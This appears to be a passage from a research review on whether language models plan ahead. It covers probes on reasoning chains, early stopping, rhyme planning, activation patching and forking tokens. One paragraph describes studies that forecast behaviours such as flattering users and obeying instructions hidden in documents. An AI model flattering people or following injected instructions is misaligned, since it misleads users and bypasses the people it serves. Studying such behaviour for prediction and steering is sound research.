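The probes learned from forced answers, so they share that method's weaknesses. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer may make a model choose when it would otherwise have kept deliberating. Their boundary marks the point where the model would give its final answer if interrupted, but without the interruption it may still consider other answers after that point.

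### Stopping when the answer is readable

If the rest of the chain rarely changes the answer, stopping early saves tokens. Boppana and colleagues stopped each chain once the probe's confidence passed a threshold, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. In their abstract, they report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work, lists the results at a threshold of 95% in its summary, *Reasoning Theater*.

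| Result | R1 on MMLU | R1 on GPQA-Diamond | GPT-OSS on MMLU | GPT-OSS on GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens saved | 67.7% | 33.4% | 61.3% | 26.1% |
| Share of full accuracy kept | 96.7% | 100.8% | 94.9% | 98.2% |

A lower confidence threshold saves more tokens. At 80%, R1 used half as many tokens on GPQA-Diamond and kept 97% of its accuracy. On average, then, the second half of the tokens added little accuracy, which complicates the claim that R1's reasoning on those questions is almost entirely genuine.

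Scalena and colleagues lost more accuracy for similar savings. When GPT-OSS-20B stopped at the first sentence that the probe classified as showing the final answer, it saved 39% of its tokens on MATH-500 and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five such sentences in a row saved 26% and kept 98%. Stopping every chain after a fixed share of its length did worse, so the probe detects something about the individual chain.

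Successful early stopping shows that the later text was usually unnecessary for the answer, but the model need not have decided. Stopping early saves just as much text when the model strongly favours the right option and would confirm it 97 times out of 100 as when it has already decided.

### The candidate about to be named

Han and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that a probe may be reading the next name the model will write and not its conclusion. Suppose a model is working out which of five people holds a key, and will conclude that it is Ben. Halfway through, it is about to write "Anna" while ruling her out, so its hidden state must already contain what it needs to produce "Anna". A probe could read that name from the state, and when the next name happens to be Ben, the result looks like an early decision.

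To separate the two, Han and colleagues trained the same kind of small probe twice on the same hidden states. One version predicts the next candidate the model will mention, *M*, and the other its final answer, *F*. They took the token just before the model first names a wrong candidate, using only correct chains in which it hasn't yet named the right one. *M* and *F* therefore always differ. With *K* candidates, the gap between the two is

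gap = [accuracy(*M*) − 1/(*K* − 1)] − [accuracy(*F*) − 1/*K*]

Each bracket is the gain over guessing, and the baseline for *M* is higher because *M* is never the right answer.

The main test used DecisionDepth, a set of artificial puzzles in which the model follows rules to choose among several candidates. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe predicted the next mention with an accuracy of 0.966 (chance 0.234) and the final answer with 0.221 (chance 0.186):

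(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 = 0.697

Han and colleagues report a gap of 0.696, calculated from unrounded figures. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.575. In Qwen3.5-4B the gap was also large at every layer tested from the 20th on, so it isn't limited to the last layer, which has to produce the next token.

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it in its conclusion.

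| Position relative to the answer in the conclusion | Accuracy for the final answer |
|---|---|
| 16 tokens before | 0.182 |
| 4 tokens before | 0.393 |
| 1 token before | 0.857 |
| 2 tokens after | 0.389 |

A model doesn't lose its decision two tokens after stating it, so given the fall afterwards, the probe is probably detecting the word at these positions rather than a stored conclusion.

The low score for the final answer could also mean that the probe was too weak to find it. To check, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's vector to each hidden state and retrained the probe. Accuracy rose from 0.221 to 0.975 with the full vector, 0.317 with a tenth of it and 0.249 with about a thirtieth, so the probe would have detected even a faint signal of this kind. It could still have missed an answer that the model encodes in another form.

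The researchers also swapped hidden states. When they replaced the state just before one candidate's name with the state from before another's, the model named the second candidate in 70% of cases. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap. This suggests that the candidate a model is about to name can have little to do with its conclusion, though the experiment was exploratory and the researchers' other attempt to intervene failed its own checks.

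The objection applies most directly to a logit lens, which shows the token the model would write next. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) treated a model as committed whenever a logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, on only 62% of steps did this signal agree with whether the answer had appeared in the text. They attribute most of the mismatches to text written after the model had settled. But on MMLU-Pro exam questions, agreement was 90% for Qwen2.5-7B, 19% for the 14B version and 90% for the 32B version. Differences this large within one model family probably reflect the measurement more than how the models reason.

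### When the final answer dominates

Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern when they let Qwen3-8B reason about MMLU questions and used an attention probe over the whole chain of thought so far, as Boppana and colleagues had done. They again looked only at positions where the next option letter differed from the final answer. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 points, while the probe for the next letter beat its baseline by 23.

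The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 40 points even before the model had referred to any option by letter, so an upcoming mention of a letter can't explain the probe's success. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, which shows that it wasn't simply solving the questions.

The sizes of the two gains aren't directly comparable, because the final answer stays the same throughout a chain while the next letter keeps changing. An attention probe can collect evidence about the final answer from anywhere in the chain, but to predict the next letter it has to pick out the few states that matter at that moment.

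Han and colleagues can't say why the order reversed, because they changed the model, the task, the probe and the choice of positions at the same time. The reasoning on the puzzles was also written as ordinary explanations, while Qwen3-8B ran in its thinking mode. The researchers tried to separate some of these factors by testing two models on both tasks with the same type of probe. But the probes for the next mention didn't train reliably on the puzzles, so the comparison was incomplete.

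One half of it did give results. On MMLU, Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states also revealed its final answer more clearly than the answer it mentioned next, by about the same margin as Qwen3-8B's at the layers with valid probes. Qwen3.5-4B had shown the opposite pattern on the puzzles. The result is exploratory because an earlier training check had failed, but it makes the choice of model an unlikely cause of the reversal. The task, probe, positions and thinking mode are still possible causes.

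### Task, probe and model

Differences between tasks explain much of the apparent conflict with Tele-Lens. Xu and colleagues also found early signs of the answer on MMLU and CSQA, but with the same models and type of probe they found none on Parity and Cycle. Boppana and colleagues, also using a fixed model and probe, saw R1's average fall from 88% on MMLU to 68% on GPQA-Diamond. A model can often recall a fact in one pass, but it can't state the result of a long count it hasn't done yet. Similarly, Llama-3.1-8B scored at chance on DecisionDepth without written reasoning, so there was little reason to expect an early answer in its hidden states.

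Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On MMLU, the best probe's average accuracy rose from 55% for the smallest distilled version of R1 (1.5 billion parameters) to 73% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 88% for R1 itself. Xu and colleagues used models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, so part of the difference on knowledge questions may be that R1 can answer more of them without reasoning.

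The type of probe affects how strong an early answer looks. The gap between 32% and 88% for R1 shows how much a single-state probe can miss, although the probe that scored 32% was linear and Tele-Lens isn't. An attention probe might therefore find a confident answer on MMLU where Xu and colleagues describe a vague gist. A better probe would probably not find early answers on Parity, because Qwen3-32B does no better than chance there when it has to answer immediately.

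Nobody has yet run both kinds of probe on the same model across both kinds of task, so we don't know how much of the results is due to the probe and how much to the model. On recall questions, the evidence supports an early decision in a substantial minority of chains, the ones where confidence starts high and never drops. On tasks that need written steps, the answer usually becomes readable only once the model has worked it out or is about to write it.

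## Does the model use the future word that a probe can read?

Only intervening on a hidden state can show whether the model uses a future word that a probe can read there. Rhyming couplets suit this test well because the end of the first line limits which words can end the second, the rhyme is typically about eight tokens away, and a pronouncing dictionary can check whether the lines rhyme. The words in between are fairly free, so if they lead up to a particular rhyme, the rhyme probably influenced them.

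Couplets don't show how far a model looks ahead in a proof, because finding a rhyme takes no long calculation and the model has everything it needs before it starts the second line. But the distinction between what a probe can read and what the model uses also applies to reasoning. In both cases, the earlier text, whether the first line or the question, stays available through attention, so the model can retrieve what it needs later instead of relying on an earlier forecast.

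### A rabbit at the line break

The best-known evidence that a model uses a future word comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku's most likely next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected Haiku to write the line word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

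The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder to see what Haiku did. Like a sparse autoencoder, this tool breaks the model's internal computation into features, in this case 30 million. At the line break after "grab it", before Haiku had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features had also helped to produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison. In another test, the researchers suppressed the features for both words and added one for "green" from a different poem. This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

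They also added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended the next line with the added word in 70% of cases. Haiku had originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes but leads naturally to its last word.

This is good evidence that Haiku can use a word represented at the line break to compose the whole line, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and describe their case studies as selected successes. Outside researchers can't repeat the work because Haiku's weights are not public.

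Anthropic's more recent *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a method for translating hidden states into ordinary sentences. When the method is applied to Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, on a simple couplet, the sentences name "rabbit" as the planned rhyme ahead of time. Like a probe's output, these sentences only describe the hidden state, so they don't show what the model does with the information.

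### What probes find at the line break

Ma and Rui tested whether a probe can read a future word and whether the model uses it, in Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama-3.1-70B. As a control, they ran probes on ordinary text, where the probes did no better than token frequencies at offset 8. They computed each of those scores on about 21,000 test tokens, so noise could not have hidden a sizeable gain.

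The three models completed 1,200 couplets, and probes predicted the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break. The word was eight tokens away on average, yet accuracy was far higher than at offset 8 in ordinary text. It was also higher than for probes on the second line's own tokens, although these are closer to the rhyme. In couplets, then, the look-ahead is concentrated at the end of the first line rather than fading steadily with distance.

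The signal grew with model size. In the Gemma 3 family, the advantage of the line break over the first token of the second line rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters showed no clear advantage, but the largest model in each family showed one.

A probe can succeed even if the model has not chosen a word. If the state at the line break records that the first line ended in "fright", the probe can learn that "night" and "light" often follow. Probes on the rhyme word itself did well from the early layers, where a hidden state holds little besides the word's identity, so that word alone seems to be enough for a good guess. Ma and Rui acknowledge that the state at the line break may pick up the information through attention without any later computation using it.

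### Swapping one hidden state for another

Activation patching can test whether the model uses the information. Take another of Ma and Rui's first lines, "She felt a sudden sense of fright", which a model might follow with "and hoped that dawn would end the night". The test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the same prompt with "fear" in place of "fright", and store its hidden states.
2. Run the model on the "fright" prompt, but at one token and one layer, replace the hidden state with the stored one from the same place.
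3. Let the model finish the second line.
4. Repeat this many times and count how many lines rhyme with "fear".

In one such run, Ma and Rui patched the rhyme word itself in an early layer, and the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". This patch is almost the same as changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt, so the result confirms that the model rhymes with the first line but gives no evidence of a plan.

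Patching the line break is more informative because that token is the same in both prompts, so its hidden states can differ only because attention has brought in information about the preceding word. If swapping them changes the rhyme, the model must be taking the rhyme at least partly from the line break. The prompts Ma and Rui print also supply the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch can't work by changing how the line begins.

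The table gives the share of lines that took the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden states in all layers at once. Each figure is based on 100 lines.

| Model | Rhyme word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Of the 14 models tested, only Gemma 3 27B clearly used the state at the line break. The others took the rhyme from the original word, even when a probe could read the rhyme at the line break.

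Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma 3 27B differs. Replacing the rhyme word's state in the early layers changed the rhyme, but this stopped working at around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected 63% of the lines. So the model copies the rhyme to the line break partway through its layers and then takes it mainly from there. The 63% figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%) because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts.

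Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads. Each attention layer contains many heads, and each head draws on earlier tokens separately. The researchers ranked the heads by how strongly each one linked the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top three did almost nothing, but patching the top five redirected 46% of lines. In a stricter test, they passed on only what these five heads had taken from the rhyme word. This redirected 57% of lines, nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole state. Patching randomly chosen heads had no effect, so the redirection isn't just caused by disturbing the network.

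Although Gemma 3 27B uses its hidden state at the line break, it can rhyme without it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, prevented the model from attending to the line break, to the rhyme word, or to both while it wrote the second line. It rhymed well with either one blocked and failed only when both were. Patching gives the model misleading information at the line break, whereas blocking gives it none, so it can fall back on the rhyme word.

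### When an intervention changes the wrong word

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for Haiku's mechanism in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. The most direct test used Gemma 2 2B and pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin replaced one poem's hidden state at the following line break with the other poem's, in every layer, and let the model write the fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the replacement, a difference that could be chance. The two poems' hidden states differed at the line break, so the information was present but had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

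Adding features at the line break strongly affected the next line's first word instead of its last. In one set of tests on Gemma 2 2B, the word that Jacopin injected became the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out," which begins with the injected "around" but still ends in the poem's own rhyme sound.

These lines would have passed a test that only checked whether the injected word appeared. Haiku's results are more convincing because the injected word came at the end of lines that began differently. Jacopin therefore thinks the failure in small models limits how far Anthropic's finding generalises but doesn't refute it. Ma and Rui's results support this, since patching the line break had no effect in the Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters.

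### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

Maar and colleagues divide planning into forward planning, which forms a representation of a later word, and backward planning, which uses that representation to choose the words in between. They tested both in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

As in the tool-call experiments, they steered with a difference between averages. They took one average over first lines for each of two rhyme sounds, and added the difference to only one token's hidden state. After a first line ending in "reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B tended to end the second line with "every trick". When steered towards words that rhyme with "pain", it tended to end it with "sun and rain".

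Steering the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming. Steering the line break had a large effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. This fits Ma and Rui's patching results. In their own steering experiments, Gemma 3 27B was again the only one of their three largest models that responded at the line break.

To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model complete the remaining fragment, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". In every model, words that rhyme with "brick" came back more often than chance, so the fragment itself must lead towards them. Lines written while the model was steered towards a new rhyme led towards that rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines led towards their own. Maar and colleagues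 conclude that all these models plan implicitly, even at 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a different conclusion about Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for another. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly successful given that the 14-billion model rhymes only about 60% of the time without steering. But the rest of the second line didn't seem to lead up to the new rhyme. When the researchers removed the last word from both the steered line and the original one and kept steering, the models completed each with the new rhyme equally often.

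The two tests measure different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in the prompt and kept steering at its end, so the model could take the rhyme from there whatever words the second line contained. Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, so their test is better at detecting slight preparation, but it also counts very short preparation, since "sun and" is enough to suggest "rain".

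The mechanisms the two teams found suggest that preparation does tend to be short. In the Gemma 2 9B examples that Maar and colleagues analysed, two attention heads accounted for most of the steering effect. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect word choice only near the end of the second line. In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen found features that become active when a line is nearly finished and make the model attend to the first line for the rhyme sound.

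The open models also seem to represent the rhyme's sound more than a particular word. Maar and colleagues tried to steer the two Gemma models towards either "night" or "light", which rhyme. This changed a word's probability by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B, a weaker effect than steering between rhyme sounds. For most of these models, it would therefore be misleading to say they have chosen a future word at the line break, even if a probe can guess it correctly.

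### Planning over a word or two

The evidence for planning is stronger at short distances. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen3 models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural ending is "an accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models wrongly wrote "a", strengthening these features made "an" much more likely.

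A related task shows that a model can have information without using it. The prompt gives the starting number of animals and the number that went away, and the model must complete "Now there" with "is" or "are" followed by the remaining number. Small models could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on Gemma 3 27B. In one question, there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and the model normally writes that there "are 3". Steering at the question mark made it write "is" in 93% of runs and "1" in 58%. When the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never wrote "1", so steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. Planning the number is closer to reasoning than planning a rhyme is, because it takes a small calculation. But steering worked unusually well on this question. Across all questions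 of this type, it changed the number from 3 to 1 only 9% of the time.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* also reports experiments with Gemma 2 2B on short Python problems. One problem was to arrange digits into the largest possible number, which the model did by sorting them. When the researchers suppressed a feature for "sort" just before the first line of code, the model began the program differently, never sorted the digits and failed the problem's tests. On other problems it improvised, and it sometimes switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next. It also improvised on the carrot couplet, where it ended its line with "a crunchy habit" and features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

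Some of the coding examples are less convincing. In one, the supposed plan to write a "2" in a formula starts in the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. Suppressing a feature there could change how the model interprets the task, which would lead it to write a different program even if it had no plan.

### Does planning grow with size?

Larger models generally do better on these tests. Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning improve with size in Qwen3, and that forward planning develops first. Maar and colleagues found higher planning scores in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

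Size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, however. Gemma 2 9B uses it, while the larger Gemma 3 12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Architecture or training must matter too, but these experiments don't identify the cause.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model always receives the correct earlier words, so a poor choice of "a" doesn't make the next prediction harder. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote. They didn't test this idea, but it would be especially relevant to reasoning models, which developers commonly train this way.

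### Probe results without an intervention

Hanna and Ameisen also rechecked the finding by Dong and colleagues that a probe can predict which animal a model will bring into a story after reading its first sentence. In Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last hidden state of the prompt predicted the animal with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7. (F1 combines how often the probe's predictions are right with how many cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

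They then replaced that hidden state, in every layer, with one from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model was using this state to choose the animal, the other animal should have appeared. It appeared less than 10% of the time in every model tested, and in most cases the original animal didn't change. The model could still attend to the rest of the prompt, so it may have chosen the animal from the story's first sentence when it had to write one. It may also have stored the same choice in several hidden states, so that replacing one would not be enough to change the animal.

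Probes for a model's final answer also don't show that the model uses the information they read, since the model may work out the answer later from the question. The steering experiments on tool calls don't show this either, because they didn't isolate the effect of the early state.

A probe could read the rhyme in Qwen3-32B's hidden states at the line break, but the model didn't use it. Xu and colleagues looked for early signs of the answer in two models, including this one. The vague gist they found on knowledge questions might guide the reasoning that follows, or it might have as little effect as the rhyme did.

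## Is the limit set by the model, the probe or the task?

When a probe fails to predict the token eight positions ahead, the model may not look that far ahead. But the probe may also be too weak to extract information that is present, or the token may be unpredictable because it will be chosen partly at random. The task may also require looking only a few words ahead. The failure is good evidence of a short horizon in the model only when researchers can exclude these other causes.

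### What sampling leaves undecided

A model computes a hidden state before it draws the next token, so the state can't contain the result of that draw or of any later one. Suppose the most likely next token always has a probability of 0.9. The probability that the model writes the most likely token eight times in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

Even someone who knew the model's probabilities perfectly could name the next eight tokens only 43% of the time.

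Naming only the eighth token is easier, because different wordings can have the same eighth token. In this example, the best possible accuracy with one guess is between 43% and 90%. It will be near the bottom of that range if the alternative wordings differ in length. If the model writes "so" where it might have written "this means that", every later token comes two places earlier, and a probe for offset 8 will often miss even if the rest of the sentence is the same.

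The ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach from the text so far. To estimate it for top-5 accuracy, researchers can sample many continuations from the same point and find the five most common tokens at offset 8. They then count how often one of those five appears at that offset in a fresh batch of continuations.

A small gain over the baseline is ambiguous without a ceiling. For example, if a probe scores 40% at offset 8 and token frequencies alone give 38%, the gain is half of the possible improvement when the ceiling is 42%, but only about a twentieth when the ceiling is 80%.

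But sampling can't explain every failure. The 7B model that Xu and colleagues trained almost always got Parity right, so anyone who counted the digits in the question could have predicted its answer before it began writing. Yet the probe did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, which suggests that the model was the cause.

### Forking tokens

For most questions, nobody can read the ceiling off the problem like this, so researchers have to measure how the likely outcomes change as the model writes. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. They let it write one response. Then they went back to each token *t* and listed every token *w* that had at least a 5% chance of appearing there. From each of these, they had the model continue 30 times and recorded the final answers.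 If *o*(*t*, *w*) is the distribution of final answers after *w*, the outcome distribution at *t* is

*o*(*t*) = Σ*w* *p*(*w*) · *o*(*t*, *w*)

where *p*(*w*) is the model's probability for *w*. A forking token is one where a different draw would lead to a very different distribution.

In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, its most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34 it began the name Mia Sara, an actress born on June 19, 1967, and almost every continuation from there ended with her as the answer. No probe could have reliably predicted this answer before token 34, because the model had not yet sampled the name.

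Some forks come very late. In one physics problem, when the model was about to state the acceleration, the next digit had a 54% chance of being 9 and a 29% chance of being 8, and the two digits led to different answer options. Other forks look trivial. In one word problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

The researchers tested 30 questions per task and found at least one fork, or abrupt change, in 63% of responses on a letter-joining task, 43% on MMLU, and 27 to 32% on mathematics and multi-step factual questions. They found none on a simple coin-flip task. Where they detected no fork, the model mostly favoured one answer throughout, so a good probe could in principle have predicted that answer from the start.

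Estimates from thirty continuations are noisy, though. If an answer's true share is 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 MMLU questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, drawing 200 continuations for each likely token. The curves became smooth except at a few forking points. The noise shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as expected for independent draws. Much of the apparent sensitivity to individual tokens therefore came from small samples.

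The limit on how accurately final answers can be predicted therefore doesn't fall steadily with distance. Between forks, the odds of each answer hardly change, so a hidden state could contain information about an outcome hundreds of tokens away. Before a fork, it can contain at most the odds of each branch. Xu and colleagues found a similar concentration when they estimated how reliable a whole chain was, with readings from just five positions outperforming their best baseline by 9%.

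### Predicting the odds

If a model answers A in 60% of rollouts and B in the rest, a probe that assigns exactly those probabilities is perfect. But if researchers score the probe's most probable answer against single rollouts, they will count it wrong 40% of the time. A fairer test compares the probe's probabilities with how often each answer appears when the model is resampled.

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes in this way for behaviours such as refusing a request, flattering the user and obeying an instruction hidden in a document. Depending on the model and test set, 23 to 88% of prompts led to more than one outcome in ten attempts. The researchers then sampled ten continuations after every sentence and trained the probes to predict how often the behaviour followed. The probes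 identified the more likely outcome 64 to 91% of the time.

Ten continuations are too few to estimate a probability precisely. In one example, a response had a 70% chance of complying with a request if it began with "Okay" and a 40% chance if it began with "Alright". Kortukov and colleagues attribute the difference to wording, but a 30-point gap between two samples of ten could easily be chance. This sampling noise also makes the probes look worse than they are. They were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points on the open-ended tasks, but where the true probability is 50%, even a perfect probe would appear off by 12 points on average because the measured frequencies vary that much.

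These results leave open whether the probes used more than the visible text. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included a control for this in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They trained two linear probes to predict Llama-3.2 3B's outcome distribution, one on Llama's own hidden states and the other on those of Gemma-2 2B as it read the same text. They measured the error as KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction.

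| Predictor of Llama's outcome distribution | Error |
|---|---|
| Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |
| Gemma's hidden states on the same text | 0.19 |
| Always predicting the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal odds for every answer | 1.53 |

Probes on Gemma's hidden states achieve most of the improvement over the simple guesses, even though those states can't contain Llama's plans. The remaining gap suggests that Llama's states hold extra information about its own future output, but Llama is also the larger model and may represent the text better. The experiment covered only ten mathematics questions, and the probes were trained and tested on different tokens of the same responses, where neighbouring tokens have nearly the same outcome distribution.

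In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) extended this approach from forecasting a few possible outcomes to forecasting hidden states. They had Qwen3.5-9B answer 500,000 prompts four times each and averaged the hidden states at one layer over each answer. They trained networks to forecast these averages from the prompt's hidden states alone. Some networks forecast only the expected average, while others forecast the full distribution of averages across possible answers.

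The forecasts improved as the number of training prompts grew, and they worked on datasets not used in training. They also showed which prompts would produce varied answers. For the better method, the rank correlation between predicted and actual variation was 0.83 on prompts like those in training and 0.61 to 0.68 on the other datasets. But the forecasts overestimated the variation by 30 to 96%.

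This doesn't extend the horizon for the reasoning path, because an average over the whole answer discards the order of the steps. Two solutions that take the same steps in a different order can look almost alike. He and Jiralerspong also found that the networks forecast the answers of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 nearly as well from the hidden states of the older Qwen2.5 as from those models' own states. Much of what the networks forecast must therefore follow from the prompt, as with the predictions of answer length that transferred between models.

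### Measuring shared information without a trained predictor

If sampling didn't cause a low score, the probe may have. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by measuring the dependence between present and future hidden states without training anything to predict one from the other.

The method first compresses each group of hidden states into a single code. An encoder network turns the group into a short vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook. A decoder is trained to rebuild the original states from that entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and varied use of the codebook, and uses no information about which future belongs to which prompt.

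One code, *A*, summarises the hidden states on the prompt in all layers but the last. Another, *B*, summarises the last layer's state at one later token, which determines the model's probabilities for the token after it. The researchers count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ*a* Σ*b* *p*(*a*, *b*) log₂ [ *p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*)) ]

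Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one code reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose *A* and *B* each have two equally common codes. If *A* always determines *B*, the mutual information is 1 bit. If they match 90% of the time, it is 0.53 bits, and if they are unrelated, it is 0.

The values depend partly on how the states are compressed, so they don't measure how much a model plans. With 64 possible codes for the later state, they can't exceed 6 bits, whatever the model has computed. The compression also discards most of the detail, in one task reducing an average of 591,360 numbers to one of 256 codes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues therefore divide each value by the largest in the same experiment and compare results only within that experiment.

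Chance pairings in a finite sample also push such estimates up. The paper's appendix treats this error as downward, so its proposed correction would make the error larger. The error should be similar at every distance, though, so it could make a decline look shallower but probably couldn't produce one.

The researchers also trained ordinary probes, built as two-layer networks, on a model that had learned an artificial grammar almost perfectly. Each probe received all the hidden states on the prompt and predicted the token at one later position. The probes were clearly better than chance only for the next token. Beyond that, accuracy hardly changed with distance. Probes trained to predict the later hidden state instead of the token had similar errors at every distance.

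On the same model, the mutual information was highest for the next token and declined over the following ones. The probes had to find a weak signal in several hundred thousand input numbers and could easily have fitted accidental patterns instead. Giving a probe more hidden states doesn't help if it can't learn which ones matter. The one-token horizon the probes suggest may therefore not be the model's actual limit.

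### Tasks that reward looking ahead

The method's main result is that the horizon depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the smallest GPT-3's architecture. On the grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can come next, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. A model more than twice as large showed the same rapid decline, although size had clearly affected planning in couplets.

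On a path-finding task, information about later tokens stayed high. Each prompt lists the links of a network in random order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. In a simplified example, the links are 1–9, 7–2, 9–5, 1–3, 3–7 and 5–2, so both 1 9 5 2 and 1 3 7 2 are correct paths. The hidden states on the prompt contained more information about the second middle node than about the first.

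Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare this to working backwards from the goal, but the second middle node is also easier to find. In the short puzzles, the goal has only two neighbours, both on correct paths, while the start has four, two of which lead nowhere. A model can look up the goal's neighbours in the list without having solved the puzzle, so the high value shows long look-ahead but not necessarily a finished plan.

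Training that directly rewards look-ahead might lengthen the horizon. To test this, the researchers trained some models to predict several upcoming tokens at each position instead of one. On the grammar, the decline became slightly slower. On longer paths, the information was spread a little more evenly and accuracy rose from 60% to 85%. But accuracy was slightly lower on short paths, and the paper's conclusion reports no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

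### Paths the model doesn't take

A model could also look ahead along several paths at once. A probe trained to predict the text the model went on to write would miss this. To test for it, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues gave each puzzle two correct paths and at least one decoy that never reaches the goal. They then divided the information the prompt's hidden states held about the unused correct path by the information they held about a decoy. A ratio above 1 means the hidden states held more information about the unused path than about the decoy.

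| Training | Short paths: ratio | Short paths: accuracy | Long paths: ratio | Long paths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The two paths share no middle nodes, so the trace of the unused path doesn't come from the path the model wrote. The trace may still be a by-product of the search. A model that searches backward from the goal will find both correct paths before it can choose between them, but it won't find the decoys.

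In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) looked for unchosen paths in Gemma 4 31B, a much larger general-purpose model. Each puzzle gave the rules of a small network in which A and B open separate branches, and the model had to reply with the letter of the better branch. Just before the reply, Sion used a probe to try to identify a state on the branch the model was about to reject.

In Sion's preregistered main test, the probe had to choose correctly among six candidates in both of two related puzzles. It succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% for guessing and 19.5% for a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice. The probe represented each candidate by the general vectors for its tokens, without the context of the puzzle. It couldn't reliably identify even states that the prompt linked directly to the chosen letter, so its failure is weak evidence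 that the model held nothing about the rejected branch.

When Sion represented the candidates by their hidden states in context, the probe was right in up to 69% of pairs. But there were only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch, so a probe could identify the state on the chosen branch and pick the other. A control that did this scored 82%.

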